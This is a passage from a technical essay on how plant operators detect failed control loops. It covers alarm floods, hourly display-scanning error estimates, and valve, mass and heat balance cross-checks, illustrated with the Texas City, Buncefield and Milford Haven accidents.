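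This alarm would have passed several of the tests for a protection layer in a hazard review. It had a named signal, a working sensor and a high priority. Reviewers would also have had to consider which other alarms would be sounding at the time, since the upset that overfilled the drum was setting off hundreds of them.

### An experiment with failed controllers

Accidents can't show how often operators succeed. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, measured this on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They split 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm system and paper procedures. The second had an alarm system that filtered and prioritised the alarms. The third also had on-screen procedures. The fourth had all of this plus AI software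 that detected the fault early, explained the likely consequences and gave a shortened set of recovery steps.

Every participant faced three failures, two of which were failures of a controller:

- The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The tank's main nitrogen supply fails, and the operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, while regulating a pump to hold the pressure.
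- A temperature control fails in the heat recovery section and the reactor starts to overheat, with a flood of alarms. Only a worker outside can repair the cooling, so the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down for 18 minutes.

The paper analyses 87 participants. It gives success rates as estimates from a statistical model fitted to the results, and not as raw counts:

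| | Basic alarms | Prioritised alarms | Plus screen procedures | Plus AI support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Temperature control fails, with alarm flood | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |

Both controller failures set off alarms, but nearly everyone handled the pressure controller failure and most people did not handle the temperature controller failure. The description "Control loop fails, operator responds to alarm" fits both cases. A reviewer who gave each response the usual failure probability of 0.1 would overestimate the operators' failure rate for pressure control by a factor of five or more, and underestimate it for temperature control by about the same factor.

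The alarm flood does not fully explain this, because the temperature scenario was also harder in that the operator could not fix the fault. The number of alarms was the best single predictor of failure in the fitted model, but part of that link exists because an operator who is losing control of a plant sets off more alarms.

The benefit of better alarms is clearest in the hardest scenario, where the second group failed less often than the first and kept the reactor stable for longer. If prioritising the alarms had no effect, a gap in failures at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two should look significant by chance. The number of alarms activated in the hardest scenario did not differ significantly between the groups, so prioritising may have helped people pick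 out the important alarms without reducing the total. The second group had clearly fewer alarms only in the pressure scenario.

Screen procedures and AI support mainly helped participants respond faster, mostly in the easier scenarios. The paper reports statistical comparisons of response times but no averages. In the pressure scenario, participants with screen procedures corrected the nitrogen flow sooner than those with paper ones. Participants with AI support switched to manual control and recovered the pressure sooner in both tank scenarios, and switched to the backup supply sooner in the nitrogen scenario. Neither tool produced a significant improvement in the flood. Speed may not have determined success, because the time participants took to switch to manual control did not usefully improve the models' predictions of it.

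The apparent decline from 52% to 36% and 31% in the flood is also uncertain. Neither step was statistically significant, and a second model in the same paper reverses the order, with estimates rising from 31% for the first group to 45% for the fourth. That model appears to treat the group number as a quantity with a single steady effect, so it would tend to show a rise or fall across all four groups whatever happened in the groups between. The effect of the AI support in a flood is best treated as unknown. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) studied 47 participants on the same plant and found better performance and a lower workload with the software, but warned of over-reliance on it.

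The participants were students, and operators who have run a unit for years and practised the response would surely do better than 22%. In other respects, the task was easier than it would be for an operator in the tenth hour of a quiet shift. Participants knew that they were in a test, the fault came one minute after the start, and they had no other plant to look after.

### Tighter limits and more alarms

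Tightening the alarm limits can catch controller errors sooner. Suppose the temperature of the example reactor normally varies around its setpoint with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the operator looks after 100 loops that behave the same way. Suppose also that each loop gives one independent reading every ten minutes, and every reading outside the limits sets off an alarm.

| Deviation limit | Normal readings outside it | False alarms every ten minutes, 100 loops | Time to catch the stuck valve |
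|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1.2% | About 1 | 10 minutes |
| 4 °C | 4.6% | About 5 | 8 minutes |
| 3 °C | 13% | About 13 | 6 minutes |

Tightening the alarm limit from 5 °C to 3 °C gains four minutes but produces about eleven times as many false alarms, enough to keep the operator in a constant alarm flood even on an ordinary day. A two-minute delay would remove many of the false alarms but also half of the time gained. A site cannot tighten every alarm, so it has to choose the few loops where the extra minutes justify the extra false alarms. For a stuck valve, a discrepancy alarm is a better choice because it sounds after one minute and ordinary temperature scatter does not set it off.

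The learned controller's wrong move to 70 °C is harder to detect with an alarm. A low alarm at 75 °C would catch it, but it would also sound throughout every run of the cooler grade, at 60 °C. ISA-18.2's remedy is state-based alarming, in which the alarm limits change with the plant's operating state. The low limit could be 75 °C for the hotter grade and 55 °C for the cooler one.

An alarm that sounds at 70 °C works only if 70 °C is always wrong for the hotter grade. It will also sound when the learned controller chooses 70 °C and that is the right setpoint, and no limit on temperature alone can distinguish the two cases. A deviation alarm doesn't help, because it measures deviation from the setpoint that the controller itself has chosen.

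## Detection by watching trends and readings

When no alarm sounds, an operator can notice a failed loop only by looking at its readings. An abnormal reading that sets off no alarm is called an unannunciated deviation. In the example reactor, neither temperature alarm sounds between 55 and 95 °C. If a fault raised the hotter grade from 80 to 88 °C and held it there, only a person could notice.

The operator opens a display and compares each reading with the normal value for the current product, mostly from memory. A reading of 88 °C looks wrong only to an operator who knows which grade the plant is making and that this grade runs at 80 °C. If the display plots recent readings, the operator can also see whether they are rising or falling.

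A slow drift is hard to see because readings vary anyway. Suppose the reactor temperature scatters around its setpoint with a standard deviation of 2 °C, as before, and a fault adds 1 °C an hour. Two readings typically differ by about 2.8 °C by chance, so an operator who glances once an hour would wait nearly six hours for the drift to reach twice that. With a plot that has a point every ten minutes, the operator can average out some of the scatter by eye, which cuts the wait to about three hours. A narrower temperature scale also makes the drift easier to see. On a plot 10 cm tall, three hours of this drift is a rise of 2 mm if the scale runs from 0 to 150 °C and 15 mm if it runs from 70 to 90 °C.

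### Estimates for an hourly scan

The best-known estimates of how often operators miss such readings come from nuclear power. For the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) interviewed control room operators about their habits. During a shift, operators look at some displays only when something prompts them. They check others once, usually at the start, and check frequently changing displays several times.

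For displays that change often, Swain and Guttmann assume that the operator looks round carefully at the start of an eight-hour shift and scans the displays every hour after that. They also assume that one display is abnormal and that nothing draws attention to it. The table gives the chance that a single operator misses the abnormal display at each scan, given that they missed it at all earlier scans. Limit marks are lines on the display that show the acceptable range.

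| Scan | Meter with limit marks | Meter without | Chart recorder with limit marks | Chart recorder without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of shift) | 5% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 31% | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 61% | 75% |
| 4 | 64% | 80% | 74% | 85% |
| 5 | 74% | 87% | 83% | 91% |
| 6 | 81% | 92% | 89% | 94% |
| 7 | 86% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| 8 | 90% | 97% | 95% | 98% |

The miss rate climbs because operators get tired and bored, and because they are less likely to question a reading they have already accepted once. Limit marks cut the misses to a third at the first scan but make little difference by the eighth. Operators miss more on chart recorders than on meters, even though recorders show a trend, because the recorders in nuclear plants were often badly placed, crowded with several pens or prone to sticking. The table therefore includes no benefit from seeing the trend.

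Operators are much more likely to miss an indicator lamp in the wrong state. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of missing one at 99% per scan. For an alarm light that somebody has silenced and then forgotten, they put it at 90% for the first scan and 95% for each later one.

These figures apply to a general scan of the displays. If a procedure or another signal sends the operator to a particular meter, the estimated miss rate is 0.3% without limit marks and 0.1% with them. In a general scan, the miss rate for the same meter without marks is 87% at the fifth hourly scan, almost 300 times as high. Even if both numbers are rough, a written instruction to check a named reading is a far better safeguard than expecting someone to watch the screen.

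### One shift at the example reactor

Suppose the operator of the example reactor starts work at 6 a.m. and scans the displays every hour. At 9:50 a fault moves the temperature to 88 °C and holds it there. The display behaves like one of the meters in the handbook, and if it has limit marks, they are at 75 and 85 °C. The next shift takes over at 2 p.m.

| Scan | Chance of noticing, with limit marks | Still unnoticed | Chance of noticing, without | Still unnoticed |
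|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | 26% | 74% | 13% | 87% |
| 11 a.m. | 19% | 60% | 8% | 80% |
| 12 noon | 14% | 52% | 5% | 76% |
| 1 p.m. | 10% | 46% | 3% | 74% |
| 2 p.m. (new operator) | 95% | 2% | 85% | 11% |

The fault has almost an even chance of going unnoticed for the rest of the shift if the meter has limit marks, and about a three-in-four chance if it doesn't. The new operator is the one most likely to find it. If the fault had started at 5:50 a.m., just before the first shift began, the operator on that shift would have had a better than 99% chance of noticing it on a marked meter by the end of the shift.

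That contrast depends partly on Swain and Guttmann's convenient assumption that two effects cancel. They expected a new deviation to be easiest to spot at the first scan after it appeared, but they also expected an operator who had already seen several good readings to assume that the next one was good. They could not measure either effect, so they tied the miss rate to the hour of the shift, regardless of how recent the fault was.

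An operator is more likely to notice a failure when more displays are abnormal, but the gain is smaller than if the misses were independent, because an operator who skips one meter may well skip its neighbours. If *p* is the chance of missing one display, the handbook gives the chance of missing all of *n* similar displays as *p* × ((1 + *p*)/2)^(*n*−1). With five abnormal marked meters at the 10 a.m. scan, the chance of missing all five is 42%, compared with 74% for one. If the misses were independent, it would be 22%.

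None of this evidence supports a failure rate anywhere near the one in ten that a hazard review normally assumes for an operator's response. Timing also rules out that rate for fast faults. If the cooling valve of the example reactor sticks shut, Bridges's rule leaves the operator at most 30 minutes. With hourly scans and no working alarm, that time would run out before anyone looked in half of all such cases.

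The limit marks also have to suit the grade. An operator relying on marks copied from the plant's alarm settings would take 88 °C as normal.

### Judgement and old panels

The numbers in the scanning table are mostly informed guesses. Swain and Guttmann searched the literature and found no data for any of the eight points on their curve. For a marked meter, they drew on experience to choose a 95% chance of detection at the first scan and 10% at the last, then joined the two with an exponential curve. For the other displays, they multiplied the first scan's miss rate by two, three or six, divided the last scan's detection rate by the same factor, and drew a curve between the two results.

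They also gave wide bounds, such as 48% to 95% for the 74% miss rate at the fifth scan. The 9:50 fault would have a 17% chance of lasting until the shift change if the miss rates for all four scans after it were at the low end of their bounds, and an 87% chance if they were at the high end. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), the companion guide to the final version of the handbook, explains that the bounds are subjective judgements, not statistical confidence limits. Most of the handbook's error rates come from similar tasks done outside nuclear plants.

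The equipment has also changed. The table covers needles on dials and pens on paper, in rooms where an operator could see a whole wall of them. The handbook has no scanning curve for digital displays, because people have to read them one at a time. It gives an error rate of 0.1% for someone who reads a digital display regularly and knows what the value should be. A modern operator might do better than the table suggests with a well-scaled trend plot, or worse if the relevant page is not on the screen. The numbers are best used for relative comparisons. An operator is more likely to notice an abnormal reading when prompted to check it than when scanning, and a fresh operator is more likely to notice it than one who has already accepted it.

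The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since collected much broader evidence. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft from the commission's research office, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra draw on plant operation, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, along with some expert judgement. They say that many conventional methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

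Xing and colleagues arrange the evidence in 27 tables. Three give base error rates according to how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and how complete and reliable the information is. Seventeen more cover conditions that raise or lower those rates, such as mental fatigue, interruptions and screen design. Another lists the lowest error rates people achieve in good conditions, and detection is one of its categories.

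This is a sounder basis for estimating an error rate, but it provides no replacement for the 74% at the fifth scan, because the tables are organised by working conditions and not by display type or hour of the shift. The newer scheme also makes reliable information one of its three basic factors. The 1980 scanning table assumes that the display is correct and that the operator only has to notice what it shows, but in two accidents in 2005 the display was wrong.

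### Texas City: a level that appeared to fall

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured more than 100, according to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005). Operators had overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after a month of maintenance. The official account is the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

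The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. An alarm sounded at 3:09, when the reading reached 72%. A separate alarm, set to sound at a slightly higher level, failed to sound. The night operator stopped filling when the screen showed 99%, or 2.7 metres, but the liquid was at 4 metres.

The day shift started feeding the tower again at 9:51 a.m. Liquid was supposed to leave through a valve that controlled the level, but the day operator had opened that valve for only three minutes. When the operator began circulating liquid through the furnace that heats the tower, the screen showed a level of 97%.

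| Time | Level on screen | Height that this implied | True height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter's reading fell by about six percentage points an hour, when a working transmitter would have stayed at the top of its range. The fall was smooth enough to look like a high level being brought under control. According to EHS Today, the lead investigator described it to reporters as "falling back toward a normal value". The reading was still abnormal, because it stayed above the 72% alarm setting all morning. But most startups of this unit had involved high levels in the tower, so a high but falling reading would have been consistent with earlier startups.

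Feed was entering the tower and nothing was leaving, so the level could not have been falling as the screen showed. The heavy product did not start to flow out until 12:59 p.m., more than three hours after the feed resumed. CSB found that the control board did not display the imbalance well enough to alert the operators. They could not check the level by eye either, because the sight glass on the tower was dirty on the inside.

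The pressure was another clue. It rose at 12:41 p.m., and the operators opened a valve to relieve it. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top of the tower and the pressure jumped again. The board operator noticed that an alarm on a downstream drum had not sounded, and concluded that leftover gas in the tower had caused the jump. This was reasonable, because operators expect to vent such gas during a startup. The vapour ignited at 1:20 p.m. By then the level reading had been wrong for more than eight hours, and the operators had been relying on it to add feed for nearly three and a half.

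The misleading reading was one of several reasons the operators missed it. One board operator was running three units, although a staffing assessment had recommended a second for startups, and the only supervisor with experience of this unit had left at 10:47 a.m. The operators were probably also tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 consecutive days. A rested crew with more help might have compared the flows.

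### Buncefield: a level that stopped

Nine months later, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority (the two British regulators who jointly investigated the accident), reports that a gauge stuck and an independent cut-off switch did not work.

Tank 912 held 6 million litres and had been filling since 6:50 p.m. on 10 December. At 3:05 the next morning, the level reading on the control room screen stopped changing. The gauge's three alarms all depended on that reading, and it had stopped below the lowest alarm level, so none could sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow at a higher level, but it did not work because the people who installed and maintained it did not know that its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position.

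At a glance, the screen showed an ordinary, partly full tank, but the level reading did not rise between 3:05 a.m. and 5:37 a.m., when the tank began to overflow. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) puts the flow of petrol into the tank at 550 cubic metres an hour, before and after the gauge stuck. At that rate, about 1,400 cubic metres entered during that period, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity.

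Someone would have had to look at the tank's display at least twice, or compare it with the delivery, to see this. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005* describes a single computer for the whole gauging system, on which supervisors could see only one tank in full at a time. They often had three or four windows stacked and had to switch between them. Staff also had little control over the flow in two of the site's three pipelines, and the Competent Authority found that they lacked ready information for managing incoming fuel. They had got into the habit of relying on the alarms.

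Members of the public and tanker drivers noticed the vapour cloud before the control room did. By the time someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 a.m., the gauge had been stuck for almost three hours. The cloud exploded almost immediately after the alarm, probably ignited by a spark from the firewater pump. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one.

### Readings that fit and readings that don't

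Texas City suggests that operators miss a wrong reading when it fits what they expect. The crew believed the level was high and falling, and for hours the screen readings were consistent with that. Buncefield fits this explanation less well. A level reading that stays flat while a tank fills should surprise anyone, so the supervisors may have missed it simply because they were not looking at it. The reading was plausible at any one moment, and the fault showed only in its lack of change over time.

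Swain and Guttmann estimated a 10% chance that someone using a stuck instrument would fail to cross-check it until another signal, such as an alarm, revealed the problem. They thought this was most likely when the instrument stuck at a value that called for urgent action, because the operator would concentrate on that one display. If it stuck at a harmless value, they expected the operator to scan related displays as well. At Buncefield the gauge stuck at a harmless value, which was dangerous because operators who relied on alarms had no reason to look further.

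Operators also catch quiet faults. The Buncefield gauge had been sticking on and off since August, and *The Buncefield Incident* (Howard, 2013) reports that engineers were called out to it repeatedly. It was working each time they left, but the sticking kept coming back. So people at the depot had recognised a stuck gauge before, although the callouts do not show how long it took them or how many episodes they missed.

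At Texas City, operators reported before the startup that the level transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors decided there was no time to repair it. Operators also tried to open and close a pressure control valve from the control board while colleagues outside watched it. The valve did not move, and a supervisor signed the startup procedure anyway.

These cases are good evidence that operators can detect quiet faults, but they also show that people may still trust an instrument after it has been found faulty. They give little indication of how often operators succeed, because a drift that someone corrects may be recorded only in a shift log.

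In the clearest successes, people knew what they should see. A valve commanded to open should move, and a filling tank should show a rising level. Someone with a prediction that specific needs only one or two looks to find that it has failed. "The readings should look normal" is a much weaker prediction, and the falling level reading at Texas City was consistent with it.

If a learned controller chose the setpoint, the operator of the example reactor would have only the weaker prediction. A steady plot at 70 °C would look like a loop working properly, so the operator could read it correctly every hour and still have no reason to act.

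## Detection by comparing valve position with flow

A wrong reading is easy to spot when the operator has a specific prediction of what it should be. The flow through a valve depends on how far the valve is open and on the pressure driving liquid through it, so an operator who knows two of these can work out the third. Comparing physically related readings in this way is called a cross-check, and it can reveal a fault even when each reading looks normal by itself.

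### The valve equation

For ordinary liquids, engineers use this equation:

*Q* = *K* × *f*(*x*) × √(Δ*p* / *G*)

- *Q* is the flow, in cubic metres an hour.
- *K* is the valve's flow coefficient, meaning the flow of water through the fully open valve when the pressure drop is 1 bar.
- *x* is the opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open).
- *f*(*x*) is the fraction of its full capacity that the valve has at that opening.
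- Δ*p* is the pressure drop across the valve, in bar.
- *G* is the density of the liquid relative to water.

For a linear valve, *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose the cooling valve of the example reactor is linear and has a *K* of 50, and the pressure drop is 1 bar. It passes 50 cubic metres of water an hour when fully open, so it should pass 20 at 40%. If the screen shows 40% and a flow of 5, something is wrong, although neither number would look odd on its own.

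The equation also helps narrow down the fault. A flow of 5 fits a valve that is actually 10% open. It also fits a valve that is 40% open with a pressure drop of one-sixteenth of a bar, which could happen if a blockage elsewhere in the pipe used up most of the pump's pressure. A pressure reading can distinguish between the two. If the drop is still 1 bar, the valve's opening differs from what the screen shows, the valve is partly plugged, or the flow meter is wrong.

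The operator has to know the valve type. In an equal-percentage valve, each equal step of opening raises the flow by the same percentage. A typical one with a *K* of 50 passes only about 4.8 cubic metres an hour at 40% open, so a reading of 5 would be normal.

The pressure drop across the valve also changes as the valve moves. Suppose the pump supplies 2 bar to the pipework and valve together, and each takes 1 bar when the valve is fully open. At 40% open the flow is lower, so the pipework takes less of the pressure and the valve takes about 1.7 bar. The valve then passes 26 cubic metres an hour, but an operator who assumes the drop is still 1 bar would expect 20 and wrongly suspect a fault. Without a pressure reading, it is safer to compare the flow with what the same opening gave last week.

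### Commanded, reported and true position

"Valve position" can mean the position the controller commands, the position a sensor on the valve reports, or the true position of the plug inside the valve. The table shows how these can differ for the linear valve at 1 bar.

| Condition | Commanded | Reported | True | Flow reading | Command matches report | Report matches flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
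| Healthy | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Valve stuck | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5 | No | Yes |
| Plug loose on its stem | 40% | 40% | 10% | 5 | Yes | No |
| Flow meter reads low | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5 | Yes | No |

A discrepancy alarm compares the commanded valve position with the measured one, so it detects a stuck valve but misses a loose plug, because the sensor measures the stem, which has moved correctly. Comparing valve position with flow detects the loose plug, but the operator sees the same numbers when the flow meter is at fault. The operator also sees them when a stuck valve has no position sensor and the screen just repeats the command.

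The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a review first drafted in 2010, includes three events in which the control room had the wrong position for a valve and the operators misunderstood the state of the plant. At Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois, a relief valve had failed open but the display showed it closed. The pool of water that receives its steam grew warmer, which surprised the operators because they believed the valve was shut. At Crystal River 3 in Florida, the display showed the wrong position for a spray valve, and the operators had no direct reading of the spray flow to compare it with. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, a relief valve's position sensor failed, and a power fault also degraded the screens that operators normally used to monitor temperature and cooling.

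### Noise and wear

Readings never agree exactly, so someone has to decide how large a mismatch counts as a fault. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 cubic metres an hour for the flow reading, 1 percentage point for the position reading and 4% for the pressure drop. With the valve 40% open, the gap between expected and measured flow then has a standard deviation of about 0.8 cubic metres an hour. A threshold of three standard deviations is 2.4 cubic metres an hour, or 12% of the expected flow.

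The check is much weaker when the valve is nearly shut. At 10% open, the threshold only falls to 2.1, but the expected flow is 5, so the flow could be 40% too low without crossing the threshold.

Wear changes the flow to expect at a given valve position. If erosion lets the valve pass 10% more than it did when new, the flow at a valve position of 40% is 22, which uses up most of the margin. About three readings in ten would then cross the threshold even with no new fault. The site could widen the threshold, but it would then miss small faults. It could also refit the expected flow to recent readings, but then a pipe that was slowly silting up would look normal.

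Sensor noise also affects how people control a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes experiments by St-Cyr and Vicente in which engineering students had to bring two simulated reservoirs to a target temperature while meeting the demand for water. Some had only a plain diagram of the plant, while others also had graphics that showed how readings related to each other, such as a line joining the flow in to the flow out. In one experiment, 20 students did 60 trials with the sensor noise typical of industry and 50 more as it rose in steps to ten times that level. They took longer to steady the plant as the noise grew, and those with the extra graphics slowed down more.

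In a later experiment by St-Cyr, only some of the sensors became noisier. The students with the plain diagram did as well as before, but the others got worse because they had based their control on the relationships between readings, which the noisier sensors distorted. This is a drawback of teaching people to rely on cross-checks, though the noise was well above what a maintained plant should have.

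### Mass balances

A mass balance applies the same idea to a whole vessel. The liquid entering minus the liquid leaving must equal the change in the vessel's contents. Suppose the example reactor feeds a product tank with a base of 5 square metres. If 10 cubic metres an hour flow in and 8 flow out, the level should rise by 40 cm an hour. If the level reading stays flat, at least one of the three readings is wrong, or the tank is leaking. The same calculation would have contradicted the level readings at Texas City and Buncefield.

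If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the expected rise can be wrong by about 7 cm an hour, or more than half a metre over an eight-hour shift. A mass balance is therefore better at detecting a large imbalance, such as one caused by a blocked outlet, than a slow leak.

The readings also have to be separate measurements. Suppose the tank has no meter on its inlet, and the control system calculates the inflow from the level and the outflow. Each hour 8 cubic metres enter and 8 leave, but the level sensor drifts upwards by 20 cm an hour, so the system calculates an inflow of 9. The screen then shows a rising level and more liquid entering than leaving. These readings are consistent with each other, but the level and inflow are wrong. An inlet meter would still read 8, and the operator could see that this contradicted the rising level.

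The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews an experiment in which Reising and Sanderson tested how much this matters. Four groups of 11 college students ran a simulated pasteuriser and had to diagnose faults in either the process or its sensors. Two groups had a graphical display designed to show how the readings relate, and two had a conventional piping diagram. Within each pair, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had a minimal set, with the missing values calculated.

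The group with the graphical display and all the sensors did best. The group with the same display and the minimal set of sensors did worst, and the two groups with piping diagrams scored in between. Only the best group diagnosed more than half of the faults correctly. So a display built for cross-checking seems to help when it uses independent measurements, and to mislead when it doesn't. Professional operators would probably score higher, but a calculated inflow would give them no more information than it gave the students.

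### Heat balances

A heat balance accounts for energy instead of mass. Warming a cubic metre of water by 1 °C takes about 1.16 kilowatt-hours. If the reactor's coolant flows at 20 cubic metres an hour, enters at 20 °C and leaves at 35 °C, it removes about 350 kilowatts.

If the coolant flow really fell to 5, the water would spend longer in the jacket and leave at about 54 °C. It would remove only about 200 kilowatts, and the reactor contents would start to warm by roughly 2 °C every ten minutes. These figures assume a well-mixed jacket and contents that hold as much heat as water. The operator can use these temperatures to tell the loose plug from the faulty flow meter. If the flow reading drops to 5 but the coolant still leaves at 35 °C and the reactor stays at 80 °C, the meter is wrong.

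A heat balance can also reveal the temperature sensor stuck at 78 °C, which set off none of the five types of alarm. As the controller closes the cooling valve, the flow drops, so position and flow agree. But the coolant is now removing 200 kilowatts instead of 350, while the feed and the heat of reaction have not fallen, so the contents must be getting hotter even though the reading stays at 78 °C.

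This takes more skill than comparing a valve with a flow meter. The operator needs to know how much heat the reaction should release, which depends on the feed rate and the grade. The operator also has to allow for the minutes temperatures take to settle after a change.

The balance can also be wrong. On 29 June 2006, Unit 2 of the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida exceeded its licensed power because of a software error, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The software calculated a feedwater flow slightly below the true one. The plant used this flow in the heat balance that determined reactor power, so the displayed power was too low and the operator raised the real power past the limit. The heat balance could not reveal the error because it relied on the incorrect flow, but an independent measure of power might have.

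### Milford Haven: an outlet that looked open

A missed mass balance contributed to an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. That morning an electrical storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The other units also shut down during the morning, except for the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Staff tried to keep it running, but HSE thought they should have shut it down.

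The cracker's debutaniser column separated butane and lighter gases from heavier liquid. Its outlet valve stayed shut for more than four hours while the control system showed it open, and pumps kept sending liquid in. Once the column was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system to the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas.

A drum ahead of the flare was supposed to catch any liquid, and an automatic system once pumped that liquid quickly to storage tanks. Marsh (2020) explains in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* that the refinery had replaced this system years earlier with a slow recycle into the process, to reduce the loss of hydrocarbons and the cost of reprocessing them. Nobody had assessed the possible consequences. Liquid overflowed into the drum's outlet pipe, which had corroded and could not handle liquid and gas together, and an elbow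 in the pipe broke.

About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded after reaching an ignition source 110 metres away. The explosion injured 26 people. According to Marsh, no one died because few people were on site that Sunday afternoon. Because the explosion had disabled the flare system, the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and needed another nine to return to full capacity.

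The operators had one false reading, the valve position. Comparing flows would have contradicted it, because liquid was entering the column and none was leaving through the outlet. But the control room had no overview screen and no display of the mass balance, so someone would have had to suspect the valve, find the relevant flows and compare them. HSE's full report, published in 1997, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two and a half times the rate at which EEMUA expects operators to abandon an alarm system.

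Three of the full report's recommendations address this. Under Recommendation 3, displays should give an overview of the process, with mass or volume balances where appropriate. Under Recommendation 4, operators should know how to do simple balance checks whenever they have trouble with a level or a flow. Under Recommendation 6, safety-critical alarms should stand out, the total number of alarms should be one that an operator can monitor, and ultimate plant safety should not rest on an operator's response to a control system alarm.

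Recommendation 4 helps only an operator who already suspects a problem, so it depends on the overview in recommendation 3 to prompt that suspicion. Recommendation 6 still allows a LOPA to credit an alarm with a factor of ten, but it requires something else to back up the operator. At Milford Haven, the drum's original fast pumps might have provided that backup.

### An overview that depends on every sensor

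In a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Moray and colleagues combined readings from 35 sensors into one picture of a nuclear plant's steam cycle. The shape of a curve joining the readings showed the state of the plant. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators watched nine recorded events on this display or on more traditional gauges. All three groups were better at detecting and diagnosing faults with the picture, but the study also found a weakness in overview displays.

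In one of the nine events, a single pressure sensor failed and read zero. The curve became physically meaningless and extremely hard to interpret, although the plant was normal. With the same failure, the gauges still gave 34 usable readings. Moray and colleagues did not analyse the sensor failures separately, so we don't know how many people the distorted curve misled. Their observation is still a good reason to make the individual readings easy to reach from any overview display.

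### How crews test a suspect reading

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also covered a more realistic study at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, in which two professional nuclear crews each went through five accidents on a full simulator. One accident had no instrument faults, and the other four had missing or incorrect readings, two at a medium level of degradation and two at a high level.

The crews detected the faults in most of the scenarios. Typically, one person pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew, which then tested it against other instruments. Sometimes a crew opened a valve, or took some other action that should have changed a reading in a known way, and saw that the reading did not change. This deliberate cross-check can work even if nobody knows the exact flow to expect.

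When the crews missed a fault, they were concentrating on other parts of the accident or on the details of a procedure. Even the faults they caught caused confusion and delays, and instrument failures led crews to use the wrong procedures. Two crews each faced four faulty scenarios, which gave only eight opportunities to detect a fault, so "most" is not a sound basis for a failure rate. The study does show what a successful check looks like, and that it takes attention operators may not have to spare in an emergency.

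Operators also find failures by chance when two indications disagree. In one nuclear control room, the main alarm panel locked up and the crew did not notice for over an hour. An operator realized this when a separate printer recorded an alarm but the matching window on the panel stayed dark.

Operators can also notice a mismatch but draw the wrong conclusion from it. The review describes a case from a chemical plant where an upset overloaded the control computer and the screens stopped updating. Operators moved valves and waited for the readings to respond. When the readings did not change, they moved the valves further, until some were fully open or fully closed. The upset got worse and forced an emergency shutdown of the unit.

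### Faults that leave no mismatch

Some controller faults give the operator nothing to compare. Researchers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied a feedwater valve controller at an operating nuclear plant and traced how 22 failures of its signals or power supply would appear in the control room. Five of the failures stop automatic control, so the operator has to take over. All five leave some sign on a display, but none sets off an alarm.

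The other 17 leave automatic control running but reduce what the system can do, and eight of those give no indication. Comparing valve position with flow would not detect these eight either, because the valve still goes where it should. They matter when a second fault or an operator error also occurs.

In one of the 22 cases, the displayed water level falls to zero, but the controller, which does not use that signal, keeps working normally. An operator who believed the display might add water until the reactor tripped on high level. The researchers think this is unlikely because other readings would show that the displayed level is wrong. The cross-check would then protect the plant from the operator's own response. The whole analysis was done on paper, without operators, so it shows what operators could have noticed but not how often they would.

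### Finding time for the comparison

A hazard review could credit a cross-check that met the same tests as any other response. The site would have to write down which readings to compare, how often, and what mismatch calls for action. The stuck cooling valve leaves the operator 30 minutes. Comparing command and flow every 15 minutes would be just often enough, because the response would take up to 27 minutes: up to 15 to detect the fault, 10 to decide and 2 to stop the feed from the control room.

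An operator can make this comparison routinely for one loop, but an operator with 100 loops would have to check nearly seven a minute, all day. A site would have to limit the routine to the few loops where a failure is most dangerous, or have the control system make the comparison and raise an alarm.

### What agreement proves

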